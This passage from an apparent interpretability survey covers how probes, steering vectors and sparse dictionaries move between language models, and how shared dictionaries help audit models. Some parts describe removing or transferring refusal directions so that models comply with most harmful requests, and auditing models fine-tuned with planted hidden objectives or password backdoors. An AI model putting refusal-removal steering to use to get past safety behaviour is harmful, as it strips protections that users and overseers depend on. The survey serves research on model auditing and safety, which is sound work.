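| Outputs | Hidden geometry | No | The elephants of Braun and colleagues |
| Output probabilities | Linear content of the last layer | Yes | Output vectors are varied enough; fails for nearly equal probabilities, as Nielsen and colleagues prove |

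## Moving probes and steering vectors between models with a learned map

A linear map between two models' activations is enough to move some tools from one model to the other, even if the models compute in different ways. A probe and a steering vector are each a single direction in activation space, so researchers can try to use the map to convert them instead of fitting new ones.

### Two rules for moving a direction

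Suppose a researcher has a probe and a steering vector for model A and wants to use them in model B. She runs both models on the same texts and records one layer of each, $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$. She then looks for the matrix $T$ and offset $\mathbf{b}$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \lVert \mathbf{h}_B(x) - T\mathbf{h}_A(x) - \mathbf{b}\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T\rVert_F^2.$$

The last term, a ridge penalty, keeps the entries of $T$ small so that the map doesn't fit noise. She fits a second map in the other direction, $\mathbf{h}_A \approx S\mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{c}$, because $T$ has no inverse when the layers differ in width.

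The texts used to fit the map need no labels and can be about anything. *PRISM* (2026), which studies language models that call external tools, and *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), which studies visual generation models, both fit their maps on harmless inputs only. This avoids the need to collect unsafe examples for the second model.

A steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ is a displacement. When it moves A's activations from $\mathbf{h}$ to $\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}$, the converted activations move by

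$$\big(T(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v})+\mathbf{b}\big) - \big(T\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}\big) = T\mathbf{v},$$

so the steering vector for B is $T\mathbf{v}$. A probe $\mathbf{w}$ is a rule for turning activations into a score, $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_A$. To apply it in B, the researcher converts B's activations back into A's space first:

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}(S\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{c}) = (S^{\top}\mathbf{w})^{\top}\mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}.$$

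The probe's direction in B is therefore $S^{\top}\mathbf{w}$, and the constant only shifts the threshold.

The two rules can give very different directions. Suppose B has the same two features as A, on the same axes, but its activations along the first axis are four times as large:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let both the steering vector and the probe be $(1, 1)$ in A.

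| Object and rule | Direction in B | Equivalent direction in A |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, moved by $T$ | (4, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Steering vector, moved by $S^{\top}$ | (0.25, 1) | (0.06, 1) |
| Probe, moved by $S^{\top}$ | (0.25, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe, moved by $T$ | (4, 1) | (16, 1) |

The steering vector has to grow along the stretched axis to have the same effect, while the probe has to shrink there to give the same score. With the wrong rule, the steering vector hardly changes the first feature, and the probe's score hardly depends on the second. If $T$ is a rotation and $S$ its inverse, then $S^{\top} = T$ and the two rules agree, so one matrix was enough for the two models whose neurons differed by a rotation.

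### Fine-tunes of one base model

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the simplest approach is to use no map. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs trained on the residual stream of base models unchanged on the chat versions. This worked well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Replacing the Mistral chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions raised its loss from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for an SAE trained on the chat model.

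The transferred SAE explained less of the variance than the chat model's own SAE (61% versus 69%). Transfer in the opposite direction was worse. The chat SAE raised the base model's loss from 1.51 to 1.79, while the base model's own SAE raised it only to 1.63.

These figures exclude the less than 1% of activations that are of unusual size, such as those at the beginning-of-text token. The transferred SAEs could not reconstruct these activations, and the errors spread to later tokens. Transfer failed altogether on Gemma v1 2B, which Kissane and colleagues link to the difference in weights between its base and chat versions. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, a smaller project, likewise found that SAEs performed much worse on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, though they still performed well on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. SAEs therefore do not always transfer between models with a common ancestor,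 as McCann's SAE from an early Pythia checkpoint had already shown.

### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass unintentionally between models that share coordinates. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student then preferred owls too, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

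Their explanation is that if teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with how the teacher's weights changed, whatever the outputs are about. In their experiments, traits did not pass between independently initialized models.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift in the teacher's activations when it was instructed to love an animal, and used this shift as a steering vector. Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers almost entirely stopped the trait from passing to the student. Adding the vector instead of giving the instruction also passed on the trait. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a direction closely aligned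 with the vector, and undoing that part of the shift removed more than half of the trait's effect on the student's behaviour.

On this account, an "owl" vector makes a model talk about owls and also changes which digits the model prefers, in ways unrelated to owls. A student can learn the vector from the digits only if the vector changes the student's digit preferences in the same way. To test this, Blank and colleagues steered OLMo-3-7B with its own vectors for ten traits and measured how well it predicted numbers that Qwen2.5-7B had generated under the same traits. Steering made its predictions worse.

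In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters passed between copies of one model but not to a different model. A copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron model trained the same way scored 9.5%, about the same as the untrained model (9.8%) and a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers (9.3%).

Shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how far the animal's probability rose in those students. For Pythia-160M:

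| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The drop from 35.3 to 6.0 suggests that pretraining erases much of what two models with the same starting weights have in common. In OLMo models, sharing starting weights made no clear difference. The median rise was 2.1 points for models that shared starting weights but not training text, 2.5 for models that shared neither, and 9.6 for identical models.

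Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. But Tang and colleagues got the effect when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

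The failures of subliminal learning between model families are weak evidence that the families lack a common feature for owls. Subliminal learning depends on how a direction affects unrelated outputs, and two models could share the feature but differ in those effects. A learned map can test for a shared feature directly.

### Models of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They added a penalty that pushes the two maps to undo each other. Converting GPT-2 small's activations into GPT-2 medium's and back hardly changed GPT-2 small's loss.

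They also ran the first layers of one model followed by the last layers of the other. GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium had a loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and well above GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). The larger model's later layers evidently can't add what the smaller model's early layers left out. The Gemma combination had a loss of 3.28, worse than either Gemma model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

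On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70m and applied to converted activations from Pythia-160m was about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia-160m. Steering vectors transferred less consistently than probes. The researchers took vectors that make Gemma answer in another language and moved them between the 2B and 9B models. These vectors tended to work either about as well as the target model's own or hardly at all, and they worked better for more common languages. Vectors for following general formatting instructions transferred less well.

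Moving an SAE requires both rules. Chen and colleagues moved the encoder directions as probes, since they read the activations, and the decoder directions as steering vectors. The transferred SAE was worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because a linear map from 512 dimensions reaches at most 512 of Pythia-160m's 768, and the transferred SAE can't represent anything in the rest. Starting further training from it still reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%.

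In a comparison of individual GPT-2 latents before and after the move, those that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A good average over many features is therefore poor evidence that any particular feature, such as one for deception, transferred well.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models trained on the same data combine one universal set of features, so an affine map should connect the representations of any two of them. As evidence, they steer large models with vectors from small ones. *VERS* (2026) covers a wider range of sizes, using a direction from Qwen3 1.7B that makes a reasoning model express less doubt. Converted by a linear map, this direction shortened the reasoning of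 every larger Qwen3 model in the study, up to 235 billion parameters, although the steering strength had to be tuned for each.

*VERS* also reuses a tool that describes the 1.7B model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. On that model, the rebuilt activations kept 63% of the variance. For activations from two larger models, converted by the maps, they kept only 33% to 39%, and the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model. A general description requires the map to preserve most directions in the activations, rather than the single direction needed for steering.

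Whether a transfer works can depend on which layers are paired. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) took a direction from Llama-3.2-1B that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests and transferred it to larger models. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 89% of harmful test requests when the method learned which layers to pair, but with about 2% when it paired layers at the same relative depth. Qwen2.5-1.5B instead complied more often with relative-depth pairing (52%) than with learned pairing (20%). A single failed transfer may therefore mean only that the researcher paired the wrong layers.

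### Models from different families

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used affine maps and autoencoders to move steering vectors between model families. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved both probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B so that the two could be compared. They fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, without labels for the concepts they wanted to move.

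Even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. A simple steering vector is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. For probes, the researchers used

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much activations vary among statements of the same class and $\lambda$ controls how much this matters. The inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary for reasons unrelated to truth. For large $\lambda$, the formula gives the mean difference again.

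To compare steering vectors fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each one until they all changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. At these strengths, the best probes for truthfulness steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference steered the model effectively but was a weak probe for truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60 (chance is 0.5). Someone who wants to move both a probe and a steering vector to another model should therefore choose a separate direction for each use before moving them.

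The table compares the moved directions with directions fitted on the target model. For probes, it shows how far the moved probe's AUROC is above 0.5, as a share of the same margin for the target's own probe. For steering, it shows the moved vector's effect as a share of the effect of the target's own mean-difference vector.

| From → to | Truth: probe | Truth: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
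|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probe did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but part of its lead comes from the AUROC scale, which can't exceed 1. A good probe can therefore lose a third of its separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its score above chance. On a scale without this ceiling, the moved probes kept 65% to 79% and did better in nine comparisons. All twelve comparisons come from only three models, so they aren't independent.

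Part of the loss in steering may come from errors in the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. These errors may hurt steering more than probing, because a probe only requires the map to get a single number right, while a steering vector has to be accurate in every direction that affects the output. Other methods may be more accurate than affine maps. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dictionary trained jointly on four models predicted one model's activations from another's better than the best affine map did, for every pair of models.

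Using the wrong rule did as much damage as the stretched-axis example suggests. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their performance. Gemma's mean differences had almost no effect on Llama and Qwen when moved with the probe rule. A pure rotation, for which the two rules are the same, moved probes about as well as the ridge maps in all but 2 of the 12 cases, which were the sentiment probes moved into Gemma. The researchers did not test the rotation for steering.

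*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses rotations for steering. It fits each rotation on some concepts and steers with others, so the map cannot simply memorise the vectors it has to move. Its comparisons include the target model's own vectors, random directions and a rotation fitted on deliberately mismatched concepts. Such controls matter because a large enough push in almost any direction changes a model's behaviour.

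A moved vector can steer the target model even when it has low cosine similarity to the target's own vector, so judging transfers by cosine alone can miss successful ones. For sentiment, the vectors that Sadeghi and Becker moved from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet achieved about 70% of its effect. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), emotion vectors derived from text and moved by maps fitted on images had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target's vectors but still steered towards the intended emotion. Copying vectors without a map had little selective effect.

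For many concepts, it is simpler to compute new directions in B than to move the old ones with a map. Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on which model reads it, so anyone with labelled statements can run them through B and compute a new probe and a new mean difference in minutes. In the table above, the moved directions mostly do worse than these new ones. A map is more useful when the labelled examples are secret, dangerous or lost, or when the tool takes a lot of compute to train, as SAEs do.

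### Conversion without a fitted map

Moschella and colleagues (2023) avoided fitting a map by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed list of "anchor" inputs $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(\mathbf{h}(x),\mathbf{h}(a_1)), \dots, \cos(\mathbf{h}(x),\mathbf{h}(a_k))\big).$$

If one model's activations are a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of another's, these relative representations are identical, so a classifier trained on one model's will work on the other's. Stretching the axes unequally changes them. In the stretched-axis example, the inputs at $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in A have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but in B they lie at $(4,0)$ and $(4,1)$, and their cosine similarity is 0.97.

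Both models still have to process the same anchors. Jha and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement for models that embed whole texts by learning to translate one model's vectors into another's without any pairs of vectors for the same text. Such a method uses only the arrangement of the vectors, so it would fail if that arrangement were perfectly regular, as with the circle of evenly spaced months.

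### What a successful stitch can hide

Researchers have long used stitching as evidence that networks are alike. They argue that two networks must encode information in similar ways if a simple layer can connect the first half of one to the second half of the other without much loss of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues (2021), for example, used stitching to compare the representations of separately trained networks.

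A stitch can also succeed between networks that rely on different information. Suppose A recognises cows by their shape and B by the grass around them, and every cow in the training pictures stands on grass. A connecting layer trained for accuracy can turn A's activity for the shape of a cow into B's activity for grass. B's later layers then output "cow", so the combined network is accurate, even for a cow on a beach, which B alone would misclassify.

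Chen and colleagues trained their maps to match activations instead of to give correct outputs, which removes the direct incentive to find such shortcuts. But if cows and grass always occur together in the inputs, a map that predicts one from the other will also match the activations well. A probe for cow shape, moved from A to B through this map, would detect grass instead. It would look as accurate as the original until someone tested it on a cow on a beach or on a grassy field with no cow.

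## Shared feature dictionaries and reference atlases

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once instead of matching the latents of separate SAEs. The models share each latent from the start, and a label written for it in one model may hold in the others. But joint training may make the models look more alike than they are.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads and reconstructs several sets of activations together. These can come from several layers of one model or from different models. If model $m$ has activations $\mathbf{h}_m$ on a token, the crosscoder computes

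$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h}_m + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_m = W^m_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^m_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share the code $\mathbf{f}$. Latent $i$ therefore has one activation shared by all the models and a separate decoder direction $\mathbf{d}^m_i$ for each model $m$. By this definition, a feature is the same in two models if it is active on the same inputs, even if its decoder directions differ.

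This criterion is correlational, so it can merge different features. In the earlier photograph example, network A had a neuron for size and network B had one for colour. If every large animal in the training pictures were black and every small one white, one latent could represent both neurons and would look perfectly shared.

To find differences between models A and B, researchers compare the lengths of a latent's two directions:

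$$r_i = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}^B_i\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}^A_i\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}^B_i\rVert}.$$

A value near 0 means the latent contributes only to A, a value near 1 means it contributes only to B, and 0.5 means it contributes equally to both. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this score to any number of models.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, as expected for a model and its fine-tune. But a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

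In a crosscoder trained on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, the early layers of all three models tended to share latents, and so did the late layers. But the middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models, which suggests that new features appear in the middle layers as models grow.

### How the loss function creates differences and hides them

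The original crosscoder minimises

$$\sum_m\lVert\mathbf{h}_m-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_m\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_m\lVert\mathbf{d}^m_i\rVert.$$

The second term makes the code sparse, but it charges for each latent's contribution to each model separately. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in A and 0.2 in B, and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the crosscoder reconstructs it with strengths $p_A$ and $p_B$, the loss is

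$$(1-p_A)^2 + (0.2-p_B)^2 + 0.5\,(p_A+p_B),$$

which is lowest at $p_A = 0.75$ and $p_B = 0$. The latent then looks exclusive to A, although B has the feature too. The penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two latents that always fire together and each contribute to one model. A shared feature can therefore turn into two apparently exclusive ones.

According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Minder and colleagues found that artefacts of this penalty can make shared features look model-specific. Many researchers now use BatchTopK instead, which limits the number of active latents but does not penalise the length of their directions. The crosscoder in the example could then reconstruct B's 0.2 in full, and splitting the feature in two would use up an extra active latent.

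A limited number of latents creates the opposite bias. A shared latent reduces reconstruction error for both models and an exclusive latent for only one, so training favours shared latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that exclusive latents tend to fire often and to respond to several unrelated things. The bias may be one reason, because a crosscoder with few latents left for exclusive features may have to pack several features into each.

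In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter this bias by reserving some latents for A and some for B. They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving latents shortened the delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that looked exclusive.

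They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. One of Qwen's reserved latents was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, the researchers found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for.

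As a check, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a learned linear map to transfer each latent's direction to the other model, steered both models, and had a language model compare the effects. All the latents described above got the highest exclusivity score. This isn't conclusive, because steering vectors often lose some of their effect when moved between model families, even for concepts that both models represent. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no linear counterpart to Qwen's direction, and accept that Llama may still represent the concept.

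Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Results also varied between the five training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and latents for narrower topics, such as the status of Taiwan, in two or three. The researchers recommend using the method to find candidates that need further tests.

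### SharedSAE

A crosscoder needs the activations of all its models to compute the code, which is inconvenient for someone who wants to study only one model. Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) developed for vision models, can compute the code from a single model's activations. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes the code, and each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from it.

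SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, combines both approaches for language models. It covers four base models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Their tokenizers differ, so the researchers divide the text into short stretches whose boundaries coincide in all four and take each model's activation at the end of each stretch. Training then has three steps:

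1. Each model's encoder computes a code $\mathbf{a}_m$ over the same list of 32,768 latents.
2. The codes, scaled to length one, are summed, and the 128 latents with the highest totals become active in every model. Half of the time, one random model selects the latents alone.
3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations, first from that model's code and then from each of the others' codes.

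The scaling is necessary because typical activations differ in size by up to three orders of magnitude. Without it, Gemma had 93% of the influence on which latents became active. In some steps, only one model selects the latents, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model.

When each model selected its own latents, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average. SAEs dedicated to one model explained 83.1%, so SharedSAE kept 96.6% of their performance. The next table shows how strongly latents correlate across models.

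| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs of different models, each latent with its best match | 0.43 |
| Two separate SAEs of Qwen3-1.7B, each latent with its best match | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model selecting alone | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE, all models selecting together | 0.90 |

The correlation of 0.79 is 1.8 times that of the matched SAEs. On a typical token, all four models independently selected 59 of the same latents out of 128, compared with about 3 by chance.

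The researchers also labeled 90 latents separately for each of the four models, using that model's strongest examples. For 88 of them, all four labels described the same concept, but the researchers had picked most of the 90 partly for their high correlations. In a sample of 100 latents chosen only by how often they fire, a single shared label met a strict standard of clarity for just 10.6% of latent-model pairs. The dedicated SAEs did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%.

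The latents' effects agreed less across models than their labels did. When the researchers strengthened one latent in two models and compared the 30 tokens it promoted most, the median overlap was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. Some of the shortfall comes from differences in language. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. In a steering test, latents for broad topics often worked in several models, but latents that detect particular tokens never did.

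### Imposed and discovered sameness

The factor of 1.8 doesn't measure how similar the models are. The table shows that in SharedSAE, latents of *different* models correlate slightly better than latents from two separate SAEs of the *same* model. Qwen can't be more similar to Llama than to itself, so much of the gain must come from removing the differences between separately trained SAEs.

Selecting latents together can also produce agreement by itself. SPARC, an earlier method of this kind, had a median correlation of 0.94 when the models selected latents together and 0.00 when each selected alone. The zero exaggerates the problem, because SPARC's models agreed on a core of about 7,600 heavily used latents. With the same change, SharedSAE's correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.79, so most of its agreement doesn't depend on joint selection during measurement, although the models had learned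 to agree during training.

In a smaller, more direct test, Ognev and colleagues trained a version without the requirement that each model's code reconstruct the other models' activations. Reconstruction of each model from its own code hardly changed, from 94.5% to 94.3% of a dedicated SAE's performance. But the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the variance explained in one model from another's code fell from 60% to 4%. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the individual models almost equally well even though one makes the models look much more alike.

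Shared features can therefore be both discovered and imposed. A model's activations allow many sparse descriptions, and joint training selects those that agree with the descriptions of the other models. The agreement is real in the sense that each description fits its own model well, but joint training also imposes it, since an SAE trained on one model alone would probably have learned other latents.

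Several further tests bear on the question, with different force:

- On Wikipedia, which the dictionary had not seen in training, the correlation was still 0.72. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the sameness belongs to the models and not to the text. The test does rule out memorised passages, but encoders that have learned to agree on one collection of English text should largely agree on another.
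- The researchers stress that training never rewards agreement in meaning. But they write labels from the texts that activate a latent, so if the latent fires on the same texts in four models, the labels will agree almost automatically.
- In artificial data with 512 planted concepts, a shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs with free matching did. So sharing costs nothing when the models really do have the same concepts.
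- The arrangement of the latents' decoder directions was more similar across models than for shuffled pairs, with an SVCCA of 0.34 compared with 0.17. The loss does not directly reward this, which makes it better evidence of discovered sameness, but the effect is modest.

Only 24 of the 32,768 latents responded in just one model. This is weak evidence of how many exclusive features the models have, because joint training favours shared latents and SharedSAE reserves no latents for individual models.

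### Attaching a new model

A shared dictionary would save the most work if researchers could add new models without relabelling it. Ognev and colleagues therefore freeze everything they have trained and fit only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. The encoder learns to work with the latents that the original models select on the same text. To test this, they left out each of the four models in turn and attached it afterwards. On average, the shared dictionary explained about 98% as much of the attached model's variance as a dedicated SAE did. It explained slightly more than the dedicated SAEs for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer.

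The researchers compared this with their own versions of two simpler methods. Atlas-Alignment (Puri et al., 2025) linearly maps the new model's activations into a space that already has labels, and the other method fits only a decoder. The table shows explained variance as a share of a dedicated SAE's, and the median correlation with the original models' latents.

| What researchers fit | Activations that determine the code | Variance: Gemma-3-1B | Variance: Qwen3.5-2B | Correlation: Gemma-3-1B | Correlation: Qwen3.5-2B |
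|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | New model's | 98% | 97% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Linear alignment | New model's, mapped into Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 67% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Decoder only | Original models' | 80% | 88% | Not measured | Not measured |

Linear alignment reconstructs the new model's activity poorly but comes close on correlation. A linear map may therefore be enough to identify which labelled latents are active, but accounting for most of the model's activity requires the trained encoder and decoder.

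Ognev and colleagues think attachment avoids the objection about imposed sameness. It is a harder test, because the latents can no longer adapt to the new model. But the new encoder still learns from the original models' selections, so its success mainly shows that those models' latents can be read from the new model's activations. The study doesn't include an untrained network, which would be a useful control.

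### A reference atlas for audits

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) uses a shared dictionary to look for what is unusual about a new model. Wu and Che took five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one dictionary, or atlas, on all of them except Mistral and another on all except Qwen, each with 65,536 latents. In each case, they then audited the model they had left out.

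The atlas computes its code $\mathbf{z}$ from the four reference models. For the target, the researchers fit only a linear decoder $D$, so that $D\mathbf{z}$ approximates the target's activations $\mathbf{h}$. They then train a second dictionary, an ordinary SAE, on the residual

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h} - D\mathbf{z}.$$

To test the residual dictionary, Wu and Che fine-tuned each target to pursue one of three hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy or advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three seeds for each target). For the Mistral targets, the best such latent ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

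The comparison favours the atlas because Wu and Che trained each residual dictionary on the transcripts themselves. In the dessert example, more than half of the tokens came from answers to prompts that elicited the objective. They trained the ordinary SAE and the crosscoder on 400 million tokens, presumably mostly from other text. An ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts might also have ranked the objective first. The ranking also requires transcripts in which the objective is already visible, and an auditor who has those could read them instead.

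A more basic limit is that the atlas code comes from the reference models, not the audited one. Suppose the audited model has a backdoor that a certain password activates. The reference models read the same prompt but treat the password as an ordinary string, so the atlas code is identical whether or not the backdoor exists. An active latent is evidence about what the reference models represent, so Wu and Che require further evidence, such as a strong direction in the audited model's decoder or a response to steering, before they attribute the latent to that model. Some latents pass the steering test. Steering with ten latents related to refusal raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmful requests from 28% to 58% and Qwen's from 74% to 98%, and neither model refused any harmless requests.

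The atlas also leaves much of the target models' activity unexplained, missing 59% of the variance for Mistral and 73% for Qwen. Replacing each model's activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.27 for Mistral and 1.04 for Qwen, compared with at most 0.15 for the reference models. An appendix gives only 11.7% unexplained variance for a fine-tuned Mistral. Wu and Che don't explain why this is so much lower than 59%, but the two figures may weight dimensions differently, which matters when a few dimensions have huge activations.

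They interpret Qwen's large residual as a sign of how much in Qwen lies outside the reference models, which is only partly right. Even the atlas that includes Qwen leaves 53% of Qwen's variance unexplained, and the two atlases leave 31% to 41% unexplained for their other reference models. The residual therefore also contains ordinary reconstruction error and shared features that the atlas failed to learn.

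### The unshared remainder

For an auditor, the part of a model that a shared dictionary leaves out may matter more than the part it explains. Shared latents describe what a new model has in common with models already studied, but a backdoor or hidden objective is more likely to be specific to one model. It may also be active on very few texts, so leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error, and training may not assign it a latent. SharedSAE may therefore miss features an auditor needs, even though it loses only 3.4% relative to dedicated SAEs.

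The planted objectives show that a search of the remainder can succeed. When Wu and Che suppressed the six residual latents most specific to an objective, the share of answers expressing it fell from 100% to 0%, although some answers became generic. They also found a group of residual latents in Qwen for political themes such as emergency powers and the suspension of media during unrest. Suppressing these reduced the share of answers that framed social issues in terms of law and order from 100% to 42%, and left answers on unrelated subjects such as mathematics and code unchanged. But latents in the remainder come without labels, so a shared dictionary saves the least work there.

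What counts as unusual also depends on the reference models. Wu and Che note that the atlas might have included the political latents if the panel had contained models trained more like Qwen. A dangerous tendency shared by all the reference models would also end up in the atlas, and an auditor who examined only the residual would miss it.

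## Which level of sameness monitoring and auditing require

A team with a working safety tool for one model can reuse the procedure that produced the tool (method transfer), the tool itself (artefact transfer), or the account of how the model works (explanation transfer) when it moves to the next model. For a probe, method transfer means running the new model on the same labelled texts and fitting new weights. Artefact transfer means keeping the old weights, either unchanged or converted with a map. Explanation transfer means assuming that the new model uses the property the probe detects in the same way as the old model.

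People call all of these levels of sameness "transfer", so they can mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Research on why chat models refuse requests shows how much the levels can differ.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues averaged a chat model's activations on harmful instructions and subtracted its average activations on harmless ones. Removing the resulting direction from the residual stream made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This worked in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

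The result is evidence for method transfer. Each model only had to separate harmful from harmless requests along some direction that affects its refusals. The models did not have to share coordinates, because each got its own direction.

Even the method needs adjusting for each model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed such directions from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and used other prompts to choose where and how strongly to apply them. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 with a strength of 100, and Llama-3-8B at layer 16 with a strength of 2.5, which is 40 times smaller.

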